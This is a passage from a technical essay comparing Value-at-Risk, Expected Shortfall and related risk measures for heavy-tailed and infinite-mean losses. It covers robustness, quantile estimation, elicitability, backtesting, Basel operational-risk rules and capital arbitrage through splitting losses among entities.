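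By contrast, ES computed from the same fit is very sensitive to individual losses when the fitted tail index is near 1. Suppose 1,000 losses with a minimum of $10 million give a fitted tail index of 1.005. The fitted 99% VaR is $977 million and the fitted ES is $196 billion. One more loss above about $4 billion would lower the fitted index to 1 or below, making the ES infinite. Under the fitted distribution, two or three in every 1,000 losses would be that large.

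### The result for all coherent measures

The theorem of Cont and colleagues covers weighted averages of quantiles, but not measures such as expectiles. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, extend the negative result to every law-invariant coherent measure on an atomless space. They contaminate a distribution P with a share ε of losses of size κ and show that

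ρ(contaminated P) ≥ (1 − ε) ρ(P) + εκ.

However small ε is, a large enough κ moves the measure by any amount.

The proof uses the concavity of ES in the probabilities, meaning that the ES of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their ES figures. Spectral measures inherit this property because they are averages of ES at different levels. Every law-invariant coherent measure is the largest value over some set of spectral measures, and taking the largest value preserves the inequality. VaR is not concave in this sense, and a contamination smaller than 1 − p cannot move it arbitrarily far, but the change can still be large. In the running example, a contamination of 0.5% raises the 99% VaR from $3.16 billion to $7.5 billion.

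The unboundedness also follows from the earlier proof that every law-invariant convex measure is at least the mean, since the contaminated mean grows without limit as κ grows. Shapiro and Li's inequality is sharper because it starts from the measure of P instead of its mean. They acknowledge that some authors consider the sensitivity of ES an advantage, since it accounts for possible large losses.

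### Degrees of robustness

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reject Hampel's notion of robustness for risk measurement. They argue that distributions with completely different tails can be close in the Lévy distance, so a robust measure must be nearly insensitive to the tail. They cite the financial crisis, when misjudged tails led to dramatic underestimates of risk. They also object to the sharp division into robust and non-robust measures, which puts the ordinary mean in the same class as the most tail-sensitive measures.

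Their alternative adds a second term to the distance between two distributions, the difference between their expected values of |x|^r/r for some power r. Two distributions count as close only if their tails also agree on average. A measure is robust for a given r if its estimates are stable under this stricter distance, within sets of distributions whose tails are uniformly controlled. A measure is more robust if a smaller r suffices.

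For a law-invariant convex risk measure, the index of qualitative robustness is 1/r, where r is the smallest number, at least 1, for which the measure is finite for every loss x with a finite r-th moment (the expected value of |x|^r).

| Measure | Index |
|---|---|
| VaR, where the quantile curve has no jump | infinite |
| ES at any level | 1 |
| ES with its exceedance probabilities raised to a power β below 1 | β |
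| Mean plus a penalty based on the r-th moment of the bad deviations | 1/r |
| Entropic measure | 0 |

ES has a robustness index of 1, the highest possible for a law-invariant convex measure. This is a good defence of ES for finite-mean losses, because it treats robustness as a matter of degree, so an apparent lack of it is no longer grounds for ruling ES out.

The defence works only if the losses have at least a finite mean. Krätschmer and colleagues prove that a law-invariant convex measure can be robust only if the term added to the distance grows at least in proportion to the size of the loss, so the distance has to compare means. If both distributions have infinite means, that term is infinity minus infinity. With r = 0.5 the distance is defined for the running example, but by the same result no law-invariant convex measure is robust under it.

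Even with a finite mean, ES becomes less robust as the tail gets heavier. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that under Lévy-type distances, finite moments bound the error in ES only by a power of the distance that depends on which moments are finite. If two distributions differ in a share δ of outcomes and have bounded r-th moments, Hölder's inequality gives a bound proportional to δ^(1 − 1/r). Reducing δ by a factor of 100 then reduces the bound by a factor of 10 if r = 2, by only about a third if r = 1.1, and not at all if r = 1.

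The graded approach can still work when the mean is infinite if one gives up convexity. Krätschmer and colleagues prove their general theorem for any statistic that is continuous in the new distance. The power distortion, which replaces each exceedance probability t by t^γ, is continuous whenever r is above 1/γ. With γ = 2 it is robust for any r above 0.5, including some for which the distance exists in the running example. It falls between ES and RVaR because it uses the whole tail but remains stable under errors that do not change the tail too much.

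### Positions chosen to suit the measure

All these results take the firm's position as fixed. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, observe that a regulator's choice of measure changes which positions firms take. They let a firm choose the position with the lowest measured risk under its best model, then ask how the risk of that position changes if the true model is slightly different. The difference between the actual and the perceived risk is the solvency gap.

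In a simplified version of one of their problems, a firm has to raise $20 million by selling protection, the market pays exactly the expected loss, and the firm can lose at most $1 billion. The table shows the best position under each measure and what happens if the event in which the firm loses $1 billion is 10% more likely than the firm believed.

| Measure to minimise | Best position | Perceived risk | Actual risk |
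|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | Lose $1 billion with probability 1%, otherwise $10.1 million | $10.1 million | $1 billion |
| RVaR from 99% to 99.9% | Lose $1 billion with probability 0.1%, otherwise $19.0 million | $19.0 million | $29.9 million |
| ES at 99% | Lose $20 million for certain | $20 million | $20 million |

The firm that minimises VaR puts as much loss as it can into an event with a probability of exactly 1%, which VaR ignores. If the true probability is even slightly higher, VaR is almost a hundred times larger. Embrechts and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally, for several kinds of constraint and every common distance between models, and conclude that VaR has the "poorest possible robustness" in optimisation. Optimised ES positions are generally robust. Wang considers RVaR and ES hard to compare on this criterion. In the example, RVaR changes gradually, but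 the firm still ends up with a $1 billion loss that its perceived risk does not reflect.

Wang connects this behaviour to the 2008 financial crisis. According to an account he quotes, the bank UBS's risk systems treated AAA-rated securities as practically riskless, although they paid a premium, and the bank increased its holdings of such securities backed by pooled debt more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. The insurer AIG sold protection on similar securities and needed a $180 billion government bailout.

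Embrechts and colleagues solve one simple case in which requiring firms to minimise the worst VaR over all models near their own removes the discontinuity. The best position still carries a small probability of a large loss, so the requirement improves statistical robustness more than it protects creditors.

This is the strongest argument for ES, but infinite means limit it too. Embrechts and colleagues say that minimising ES requires suitable integrability assumptions, and that without them it "may be as problematic as the case of VaR". They name operational risk and the economics of climate change as fields where infinite-mean models matter in practice. If a firm keeps a Pareto loss because it estimated a tail index of 1.1, but the true index is 0.9, the solvency gap is infinite. When a contract limits every position to a fixed amount, their result for ES holds even under Lévy-type distances.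 Payment limits therefore restore the advantage of ES in optimisation, although the ES figure then depends on the limit.

### Errors and signals

Suppose a record of 1,000 losses follows a Pareto curve with a minimum of $10 million and a tail index of 2, and a loss of $100 billion is then added. Under that curve, the chance of at least one loss that large in 1,000 is about 1 in 100,000. Either somebody has entered $100 million as $100 billion, or the tail is much heavier than the curve implies.

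If the entry is an error, insensitivity to it is an advantage. The historical 99% VaR rises by about 5%, from $100 million to $105 million, while the historical ES rises from $200 million to more than $10 billion.

If the loss is real, a 5% increase is a poor response to evidence that the model is wrong. The fifty-fold increase in ES is a better warning, but the resulting ES is a bad capital figure because it is roughly the new loss divided by ten, and would be half as large if the record had twice as many losses. Refitting the Pareto curve to all the data raises the VaR by only 4%, because one observation in a thousand hardly changes the average logarithm. None of these procedures leads to the right conclusion, which is that the fitted tail needs to be re-examined.

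Whether an extreme observation is more likely to be an error or a real loss depends on the kind of loss. In the running example, losses above $100 billion are ordinary, and about 47% of records of 1,000 losses contain at least one. For long records, the total is on average about five times the largest loss, so an analyst who routinely discards the largest observation as an outlier would discard a large part of the total.

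Wang gives an example of a risk that robust measures can miss. A loss of n² dollars occurs with probability 1/n. As n grows, the distribution approaches that of no loss, so any robust measure must approach zero, but the expected loss is n dollars and keeps growing. At n = 10,000 the loss is $100 million, the 99.9% VaR is zero and the 99.9% ES is $10 million. He thinks a robust measure may be reasonable for a firm's internal management but less so for regulation. He also notes that events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 are very hard to capture statistically, so the ES figure depends on a probability that is hard to verify.

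In *Extremes and robustness*, Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006) present robust estimation within extreme value theory as a source of additional information for a skilled analyst. For example, the analyst can fit the tail twice, once with all observations at full weight and once with the most influential ones given less weight. If the two fits differ greatly, the few losses given less weight are worth investigating.

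A supervisor can usually investigate very large losses. A record of 1,000 losses has only ten beyond its 99% quantile, and the supervisor can check whether each one happened and what it cost. Guarding against typing errors is therefore a weak reason to prefer VaR or RVaR for such losses. Model error is a better reason. A supervisor cannot determine by auditing past losses whether the tail index is 0.9 or 1.1, or how high any ceiling on losses is, and VaR and RVaR depend far less on these assumptions than ES does.

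## How well a far quantile can be estimated and checked

VaR is finite for every loss, but a firm that sets capital by VaR also has to estimate it. At high confidence levels, the data contain few or no losses of the relevant size.

Suppose a firm has recorded 1,000 losses from the running example and wants to estimate the 99.9% VaR, whose true value is $56.2 billion. The historical estimate is the second-largest loss, which averages 1.23 times the true VaR, according to a formula that Kratz gives for the expected values of ordered Pareto observations. The estimate varies widely, falling below $8 billion in 5% of samples and exceeding $205 billion in another 5%. With fewer than 1,000 losses, the estimate is the largest loss, which has an infinite expected value.

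The largest of n losses lies below the 99.9% VaR with probability 0.999^n, which falls under 5% only when n reaches 2,995. A firm with fewer losses has to assume something about the shape of the tail to put even a 95% upper confidence limit on the quantile.

### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Above a high threshold, a power-law tail is close to a Pareto curve. The logarithm of a loss divided by the threshold then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the average of these logarithms estimates 1/α. This is the Hill estimator. If X₁ is the largest recorded loss, X₂ the next largest, and so on, and the analyst uses the top k losses, the estimate is

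1/α̂ = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/X_k) + ln(X₂/X_k) + … + ln(X_k/X_k)].

About k of the n recorded losses are at least X_k, and the fitted Pareto curve shows how much further the threshold must rise for the exceedance probability to drop from k/n to 1 − p:

VaR(p) ≈ X_k × [k/(n(1 − p))]^(1/α̂).

With 1,000 losses from the running example and k = 50, the threshold is typically near $423 million. Multiplying it by 50^1.25, or 133, where 1.25 is the correct exponent, gives the true quantile of $56.2 billion. But the standard error of 1/α̂ is 1/α divided by √k, which is 0.18 here, and an error that large in the exponent doubles or halves the result. A 95% confidence interval runs from about $15 billion to $218 billion, not counting any error in the threshold.

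The analyst also has to choose k. A larger k reduces the random error but brings in losses from a part of the distribution where the Pareto curve may not hold. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the record, and they recommend plotting the estimate against k and reading it off where the plot is stable. For the Alberta wildfire costs, the stable region begins near the top 5% and gives an index of 0.847. The plot for a well-known data set on AT&T stock has no stable region. The estimator is also sensitive to dependence between successive losses and, according to Chen and colleagues, to small samples.

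The usual alternative is to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over a threshold u. It has a scale β and a shape ξ, which equals 1/α when the tail is heavy:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

If n_u of the n losses exceed u, the quantile is

VaR(p) = u + (β/ξ) × {[n(1 − p)/n_u]^(−ξ) − 1}.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, quote a fit to losses from banks' asset management business. Of 1,109 losses, n_u = 107 exceeded a threshold of 235 in the units of the data, and the fitted shape ξ and scale were 0.85 and 314. The formula gives a 99% VaR of 2,402 and a 99.9% VaR of about 17,800. The standard error of the shape is (1 + ξ)/√n_u, or 0.18. Adding one standard error to the shape while keeping the same scale raises the 99.9% VaR to about 33,600. In practice an overestimated shape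 tends to come with an underestimated scale, which offsets part of the difference.

For a tail index of 0.8, the generalized Pareto estimate of the shape has a standard error 1.8 times that of the Hill estimate from the same number of losses, because the generalized Pareto fit must also estimate the scale. But the generalized Pareto estimate does not change if every loss shifts by a fixed amount, such as a deductible, whereas the Hill estimate does.

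### Why the mean-excess plot fails

Analysts often choose the threshold by looking for a straight line in the mean-excess plot described earlier. For a generalized Pareto tail with shape ξ below 1, the true mean excess is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), which is 1 at ξ = 0.5 and 9 at ξ = 0.9. When ξ is 1 or more, the mean excess is infinite.

The plot from a finite record behaves roughly like the area under the exceedance curve from v to the largest recorded loss M, divided by the probability of exceeding v. For the running example this is

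5 × (v^0.8 × M^0.2 − v).

The curve rises, flattens, and turns down once v passes about a third of M. An analyst looking for a straight line may therefore conclude that the tail is lighter than Pareto, or that the losses have an upper limit, even though they follow an exact Pareto distribution.

The median excess doesn't have this problem. For a generalized Pareto tail it equals (2^ξ − 1)/ξ × [β + ξ(v − u)], which is finite and linear in v for every positive ξ. Chen and Wang also point to Klar's 2023 diagnostic, which needs no finite moments.

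### The bias of a fitted quantile

A fitted VaR is an exponential function of the estimate of 1/α, so an overestimate of 1/α raises VaR by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Fitted VaRs are therefore too high on average. The estimate of this bias given below is the author's own calculation, not a published result.

Take the favourable case of k losses that follow an exact Pareto curve with a known minimum m. With 1/α̂ again the average of ln(X/m), the fitted 99.9% VaR is m × 1000^(1/α̂). The average of k exponential variables has a gamma distribution, for which the expected value of an exponential function is known. It gives

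expected estimate / true VaR = (1 − x/k)^(−k) / e^x, with x = ln(1000)/α,

provided that k is larger than x. At a tail index of 0.8, x is 8.63, so with eight losses or fewer the expected estimate is infinite.

| Number of losses | Expected estimate divided by true VaR | Middle 90% of estimates | Chance that the next loss exceeds the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | $3.1 billion to $1.7 trillion | 0.26% |
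| 50 | 2.3 | $8.4 billion to $460 billion | 0.15% |
| 200 | 1.2 | $21 billion to $157 billion | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | $36 billion to $89 billion | 0.10% |

A few enormous overestimates produce the average ratio of 14 between estimated and true VaR. For a firm with 20 losses, the median estimate is 13% too low, and 53% of estimates fall short of the true value.

The last column applies to a firm that holds its estimated VaR as capital. The chance that its next loss exceeds the estimate is (1 + ln(1000)/k)^(−k) on average, whatever the tail index. With 20 losses, this is 2.6 times the intended 0.1%. To restore 0.1%, the firm would have to estimate VaR at the 99.974% level, which raises the typical estimate about fivefold and the average by even more. Correcting the failure rate therefore pushes average capital even further above the true VaR, while lowering average capital to the true VaR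 makes failures more frequent.

The bias depends on how far the quantile lies beyond the data. With 50 losses, the ratio is 1.4 at the 99% level and 2.3 at the 99.9% level, where it rises to 4.8 if the tail index is 0.6. If the 50 losses are the largest of 1,000, the extrapolation covers a factor of 50 in probability instead of 1,000, and the ratio is about 1.3.

### Operational risk under Basel II

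Banks had to estimate such quantiles under Basel II, which introduced a capital requirement for operational risk. Under the most risk-sensitive of the three methods for calculating it, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), a bank used its own model to estimate the 99.9% VaR of its total operational loss over one year.

According to Cirillo and Taleb, an internationally active bank has about 200 operational losses above €10,000 each year. Because one very large loss usually dominates a heavy-tailed total, the 99.9% VaR of the annual total is close to the size that only one loss in 200,000 exceeds. Ten years of data contain about 2,000 losses, so the VaR has to be extrapolated. A Pareto curve with tail index 0.8 gives a VaR more than five times as high as one with the same minimum and an index of 0.9.

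A single bank's record was too short, but supervisors had pooled data. In a survey launched in the summer of 2002, 89 banks reported more than 47,000 losses to the Basel Committee, which writes the Basel accords. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, compared conventional actuarial distributions with generalized Pareto fits and found that the Pareto fits described the tails well. His tail indices for the eight business lines, quoted earlier, range from 0.7 to 1.2, and six are below 1.

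Later authors disagree on how many of the six tail indices are significantly below 1. Chen and Wang count two, while Cirillo and Taleb count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. Commercial banking is not among the three, although it has the heaviest fitted tail, with an index of about 0.72. The estimates were imprecise even with tens of thousands of pooled losses, because the analyst split the losses by business line and kept only the largest.

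If one business line's losses have an infinite mean, so does the bank's total loss. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, discussed what this meant for diversification across business lines, the use of extreme value theory and risk management in general. They described what Cirillo and Taleb call the "one loss causes ruin problem", in which a single loss uses up a bank's entire minimum capital.

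The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed removing the AMA. After reviewing banks' models, the Committee had concluded that the approach was inherently complex and that modelling practices varied so widely that results were hard to compare. It believed both problems had added to the variability of risk-weighted assets and eroded confidence in capital ratios. The proposed replacement was a single method that used no internal models and combined financial statement figures with a bank's own loss experience. The final Basel III package of December 2017 replaced the AMA and the simpler methods with one standardised approach of this type.

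The Committee's stated reasons do not mention infinite means, but estimating far quantiles of heavy tails would have made banks hard to compare anyway. In the table above, estimates from firms with the same risks and methods and 200 losses each commonly differ by a factor of seven. Stricter rules on modelling would have removed only part of the variation. The replacement was also criticised by Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), who found it unstable, among other weaknesses, in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. Its formula, based on income and past losses, makes banks easier to compare but no longer estimates the 99.9% quantile from each bank's tail.

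### Scoring forecasts

Supervisors can also compare a forecast with the outcome. A scoring function assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring function has the lowest expected penalty exactly when the forecast is the true value. Forecasters scored this way have a reason to report what they believe, and in the long run the better forecaster has the lower average penalty. Squared error is such a scoring function for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median.

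For VaR at level p, one can charge 1 − p for each dollar of the forecast x and a full dollar for each dollar by which the loss exceeds it:

(1 − p) × x + max(X − x, 0).

At the 99% level, raising the forecast x by a dollar adds 1 cent to the penalty and, with probability P(X > x), removes a dollar from it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as that probability is above 1%, so the expected penalty is lowest at the VaR.

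This version fails for infinite-mean losses because the expected excess over any x is infinite, so every forecast gets the same infinite expected penalty. Scoring logarithms instead, with the penalty (1 − p) × ln x + max(ln X − ln x, 0), solves the problem because ln X has a finite mean for every Pareto loss. The quantile of ln X is the logarithm of VaR, so VaR remains elicitable when the mean is infinite, as long as the supervisor chooses a suitable score.

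ES and RVaR are not elicitable on their own, because they fail a condition that every elicitable quantity must meet. If an elicitable quantity equals t under two distributions, it must also equal t under any mixture of them, because the forecast t minimises the expected penalty under each distribution and the expected penalty under the mixture is a weighted average of the two. VaR meets this condition, since if both distributions reach probability p exactly at t, so does the mixture.

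A certain loss of $100 million and a contract that loses $200 million with probability 0.5% and nothing otherwise both have a 99% ES of $100 million. If a fair coin decides which applies, the worst 1% of outcomes consist of 0.25% at $200 million and 0.75% at $100 million, so the ES is $125 million. RVaR from 99% to 99.9% fails in the same way. If the probability of the $200 million loss is 0.55% instead of 0.5%, both positions have an RVaR of $100 million, but the mixture has an RVaR of $119 million.

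In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, Kou and Peng (2014) start from axioms that economists use for choice under uncertainty. These axioms lead to distortion risk measures, up to a constant multiple, and Kou and Peng prove that the only elicitable ones are VaR and the mean. For losses with an infinite mean, that leaves only VaR. Expectiles are also elicitable, but they lie outside this family and are infinite for these losses.

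RVaR becomes elicitable if the forecaster also reports its two end quantiles. Fissler and Ziegel proved this under mild conditions, and the three figures are finite for every distribution. The proof relies on writing RVaR as a difference between the lowest expected penalties for the two quantiles. With a = VaR(p) and b = VaR(q), this difference is

RVaR(p, q) = [(1 − p) × a − (1 − q) × b + E(L)] / (q − p),

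where L is the part of the loss between a and b, which is what a reinsurer would pay on that layer. The losses above b cancel out, so nothing in the formula is infinite. In the running example from 99% to 99.9%, the layer from $3.16 billion to $56.2 billion has an expected payment of $123 million, and the formula gives the $10.9 billion found earlier. A supervisor can therefore compare the RVaR forecast with the average of a bounded quantity. The comparison is slow, though, because the layer pays nothing in 99 cases out of 100.

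Fissler and Ziegel also find that essentially no valid score for the three figures scales in proportion when all amounts are multiplied by the same factor. The ranking of two forecasters could therefore change if the supervisor switched from dollars to yen, so the rule has to specify the unit as well as the score.

Kou and Peng raise a more basic objection to joint scores for VaR and ES. One forecaster can score better than another on the pair and still forecast ES much worse. The same can happen with RVaR, since good quantile forecasts can make up for a poor forecast of the average between them. Joint scores are still useful for comparing whole forecasts, but a supervisor who mainly cares about RVaR should check separately whether the difference in scores comes from the quantile forecasts.

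### Median shortfall

Kou and Peng recommend replacing ES with median shortfall in the Basel rules. Median shortfall is the median of the worst 1 − p of outcomes, while ES is their mean. It equals VaR at level (1 + p)/2, so the 99% median shortfall is $7.52 billion in the running example. For any Pareto loss it is 2^(1/α) times the VaR at the same level, so it depends on the tail index. Because it is a VaR, it is elicitable and finite for every loss.

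Moscadelli used median shortfall for operational losses because ES was infinite in most of his business lines. Cirillo and Taleb object that it understates the risk. They cap a bank's losses at its value, which they set at 100 billion, and for trading and sales they obtain a 99% ES of 70,175, against Moscadelli's median shortfall of 7,998. The difference comes from losses far larger than any on record, so the higher figure can't be checked against recorded losses. The ES estimates also depend on the cap, and halving it lowers the 99% ES for corporate finance from 191,177 to 165,999.

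Critics also point out that median shortfall ignores everything beyond its own quantile. Kou and Peng reply with an example in which a loss of size n occurs in the tail with a probability that shrinks roughly like 1/n, so ES is the same regardless of how large the rare loss is. The example shows a limit of ES, but it does not show that the two measures are equally informative. ES includes the expected cost of the rare loss, while median shortfall hardly changes whether that loss is possible or not. ES loses this advantage when the mean is infinite. Choosing median shortfall then amounts to choosing VaR at a higher level, which is harder to estimate. With 50 losses from the running example, the expected estimate of the 99.9% median shortfall is 2.8 times its true value, compared with 2.3 times for the 99.9% VaR.

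### How long a test takes

The supervisor can test VaR forecasts directly, without a scoring function, by counting how often losses exceed them. If the forecasts are right, this happens with probability 1 − p in each period, independently of the past. Paul Kupiec turned this into a formal test in 1995, and Basel's "traffic light" rules for market risk work similarly. Kou and Peng knew of no direct test of this kind for ES. The available methods test the whole tail of the bank's model, so they can reject it even when the ES figure is right.

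Counting exceedances works for market risk because banks forecast a 99% VaR every trading day, which gives two or three exceedances a year. A correct 99.9% annual forecast is exceeded on average once in a thousand years. If a firm's reported 99.9% VaR were really its 99% VaR, losses would exceed it ten times as often as they should, and in the running example the firm would hold $3.16 billion instead of $56.2 billion.

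- After ten years, the chance that the firm has had no exceedance is 90%. With a correct forecast it would be 99%.
- A supervisor who rejects the forecast at the first exceedance can keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% for only 51 years, and in that time has a 40% chance of catching the error.
- Catching it with 80% probability, at the same limit on false alarms, takes about 300 years.
- If the true chance of an exceedance is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the same reliability takes about 9,000 years.
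- Nearly 3,000 years without an exceedance would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance is no higher than 0.1%.

Pooling data across banks helps somewhat. Thirty banks over ten years supply 300 bank-years, enough to detect the tenfold error if all the banks make it and their losses are independent. If one event can hit them all in the same year, the pool contains much less information than 300 independent bank-years would.

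Supervisors can also test the assumptions behind the forecast. If the tail above the threshold is exactly Pareto, telling a tail index of 0.9 from one of 1.1 with the same reliability takes about 150 losses there. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, that means 3,000 losses in total. A large bank with 200 losses a year would record that many in about 15 years, and a group of banks could pool them much sooner. Such a test can reject a bad estimate of the index, but it cannot show that the tail keeps its shape out to the one-in-200,000 loss.

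## What quantile measures leave out

VaR and RVaR do not measure the size of losses above their top level, even when they are known exactly. Neither changes if every such loss becomes a thousand times larger. This was one of the main arguments for replacing VaR with ES. It still holds when the mean is infinite, and the omission is then larger, because losses above any level the regulator chooses contribute an infinite amount to the expected loss.

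### Two losses with the same VaR

A Pareto loss with tail index 2 and a minimum of $316 million has the same 99% VaR as the running example.

| | Tail index 2, minimum $316 million | Tail index 0.8, minimum $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | $3.16 billion | $3.16 billion |
| VaR at 99.9% | $10 billion | $56.2 billion |
| VaR at 99.99% | $31.6 billion | $1 trillion |
| ES at 99% | $6.32 billion | infinite |
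| Chance of losing more than $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,600 |

A firm that holds $3.16 billion against either loss has a 1% probability of failing. If it fails, the unpaid amount has a median of $1.3 billion and a mean of $3.16 billion with the lighter tail, compared with a median of $4.4 billion and an infinite mean with the heavier one. A rule based on 99% VaR does not distinguish between the two losses.

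RVaR from 99% to 99.9% does distinguish them, at $4.8 billion and $10.9 billion, but it also fails to reflect the size of losses above the 99.9% quantile. If a contract limits the loss in the running example to $56.2 billion, the RVaR is still $10.9 billion, and the 99.9% VaR doesn't change either.

### Splitting one loss among ten entities

The gap matters more because firms can rearrange their losses. A firm that minimises VaR moves losses into events that VaR ignores, and it can do this with an existing loss by dividing it among several legal entities. *Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts, Liu and Wang, 2017) calculates how much capital this saves.

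Suppose a firm faces the loss in the running example and must hold capital equal to its 99.9% VaR, $56.2 billion. It sets up ten subsidiaries under the same rule, and they agree on two terms.

- Each subsidiary pays a tenth of the loss up to $3.16 billion.
- If the loss is larger, a random draw picks one subsidiary to pay the whole excess.

The loss exceeds $3.16 billion with probability 1%, so each of the ten subsidiaries has to pay an excess with probability 0.1%. An event of that probability does not affect a 99.9% VaR. Each subsidiary therefore needs only $316 million, and together they need $3.16 billion instead of $56.2 billion.

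The group's total loss is unchanged. Each subsidiary still fails with probability 0.1%, as the rule requires, but the chance that one of them fails is now 1%. The median loss in those cases is $7.52 billion, and the group has $3.16 billion to pay it with.

The version in the paper needs no random draw. It divides the worst 1% of outcomes by size into ten events, each with probability 0.1%. Nine subsidiaries each pay the entire loss in one of the nine worst events. The first pays if the loss is above $56.2 billion, the second if it is between $23.6 billion and $56.2 billion, and so on. Each of these nine has a 99.9% VaR of zero. The tenth subsidiary pays in every other case, including the mildest of the ten events, and its 99.9% VaR is $3.16 billion.

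### The least possible total

No split can bring the total below $3.16 billion. Let entity i hold VaR at level 1 − εᵢ, so that εᵢ is the probability with which it may lose more than its capital. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, over all ways of writing X as a sum X₁ + … + Xₙ,

the smallest total of the separate VaRs = VaR(1 − ε₁ − … − εₙ) of X,

provided that the εᵢ add up to less than 1. The reason is short. Each entity's loss exceeds its own VaR with probability at most εᵢ, so the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the εᵢ. In all other outcomes, every entity's loss is within its VaR, and the total loss is within the sum of the VaRs. That sum is therefore at least the VaR of X at the lower level. The argument uses no averages, so it holds for losses with an infinite mean.

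For a Pareto loss, the formula means that n entities with the same VaR level together need n^(−1/α) times the capital of one, so splitting saves more when the tail is heavier. The table gives the least total capital at 99.9% VaR for the two losses above.

| Entities | Tail index 2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $56.2 billion |
| 2 | $7.07 billion | $23.6 billion |
| 10 | $3.16 billion | $3.16 billion |
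| 100 | $1 billion | $178 million |

A lower combined VaR reflects a real advantage over pooling when separate firms hold independent infinite-mean losses, but it results only from dividing the loss when several entities hold slices of the same one.

The 99.9% VaR gives no protection when more than 1,000 entities can split a loss among themselves. For VaR at level p, Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, divides all outcomes into more than 1/(1 − p) events, each with a probability below 1 − p, and has a different entity pay the whole loss in each event. Every entity's VaR is then zero. Side bets can make the VaR negative. Suppose there are 1,001 equally likely events, and the entity whose event occurs also pays each of the others $1 billion. These payments cancel within the group, but each entity now gains $1 billion with a probability above 99.9%, so its VaR is minus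 $1 billion. Larger bets make the total as negative as the group wants. Regulators would not allow negative capital, but the requirement could still be zero.

*Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) extends the result to cases where the probabilities themselves are uncertain. The parties that share the loss could be subsidiaries, for example. It finds that the least total is again a quantile of the same generalised kind, or minus infinity. The gap remains even when the quantile allows for doubt about the model.

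### Splits between independent firms

Embrechts and colleagues also show that firms with no common owner can arrive at such a split by trading. In their model, each firm minimises its own capital plus what it pays to transfer losses, and must take between none and all of the total loss. If the total loss is positive with probability at most the sum of the εᵢ, there is an equilibrium in which the price of transferring it is zero.

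The part of the running example above $3.16 billion meets this condition for ten firms at 99.9%. Its expected value is infinite, yet each firm covers the loss in a tenth of the cases for free, because it does not have to hold capital against them. The paper's equilibrium theorem assumes a finite mean, but the conclusion holds here without that assumption, because nobody pays anything and no firm can lower a capital requirement that is already zero.

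Firms care about more than capital, so in a second version of the model they minimise expected loss plus the cost of capital. The price then covers the expected loss, but the split has the same form. For an uncapped loss with an infinite mean, that price would be infinite, which would stop the trade. Limited liability weakens this safeguard considerably, because a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, so their own expected loss is finite.

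Model error might also deter firms. Embrechts and colleagues prove that if any party uses VaR, no optimal split is robust. In the split by size, one subsidiary pays when the loss lies between $23.6 billion and $56.2 billion. If all large losses are 10% more likely than the group believed, that subsidiary's 99.9% VaR rises from zero to about $25 billion. But the theorem covers only splits in which each share is a function of the total loss, which excludes the random draw. Under the same error, the random draw's total requirement rises from $3.16 billion to about $7.2 billion. This is still far below $56.2 billion, so firms that worry about model error can choose the random draw.

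### RVaR and the other finite measures

For RVaR, suppose entity i leaves out the worst fraction aᵢ of outcomes and averages over the next bᵢ. In the notation RVaR(p, q), a = 1 − q and b = q − p. The smallest total RVaR the entities can reach by dividing the loss among themselves is then the RVaR of the whole loss that leaves out the worst a₁ + … + aₙ of outcomes and averages over the next max(b₁, …, bₙ).

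Ten entities that each use RVaR from 99% to 99.9% therefore together need as much capital as one entity that uses RVaR from 98.1% to 99%. In the running example, the requirement falls from $10.9 billion to $2.1 billion. The paper states the formula for losses with a finite mean because RVaR becomes ES when the upper level is 100%, and ES may be undefined for other losses. If every upper level is below 100%, the split works for any loss. The proof still holds because it applies ES only to losses whose top has been cut off.

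Using the whole tail with falling weights doesn't solve the problem either. Under the power distortion with γ = 2, the worst 1% of the running example has a measure of $8.4 billion. The random draw among ten subsidiaries lowers the total to $3.7 billion.

Wang defines the regulatory arbitrage of a risk measure as the difference between the capital required for a whole loss and the least total capital required after any split. For VaR, this difference is infinite for every loss. For a distortion risk measure, it is finite for every loss if and only if the measure is never below the mean. The "if" part holds because the capital requirements for the parts then add up to at least the sum of their means, which is the mean of the whole loss.

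A measure that is never below the mean must be infinite for every non-negative loss with an infinite mean, by the earlier argument with the capped loss. Together with the result above, this means that any distortion measure a regulator chooses is either infinite for all such losses or open to unlimited arbitrage on some loss.

Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, proves similar results for distortion measures that resemble VaR and explicitly constructs the transfers within a corporate network. He concludes that capital rules should use coherent or convex measures such as ES or expectiles, and his case is strong for losses with a finite mean. Hamm, Knispel and Weber (2019), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Insurance Networks*, add case studies in which VaR-based measures allow a network to cut its total capital substantially. They also find that the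 best way to manage a large network's assets and liabilities is often contrary to what a regulator would want.

### Consolidated supervision

If the measure is applied to the group's total loss, the group in the running example needs $56.2 billion whether it has one entity or a thousand. Weber agrees that his result depends on the group not having a consolidated balance sheet for each economic scenario, but argues that consolidation cannot completely eliminate the problem.

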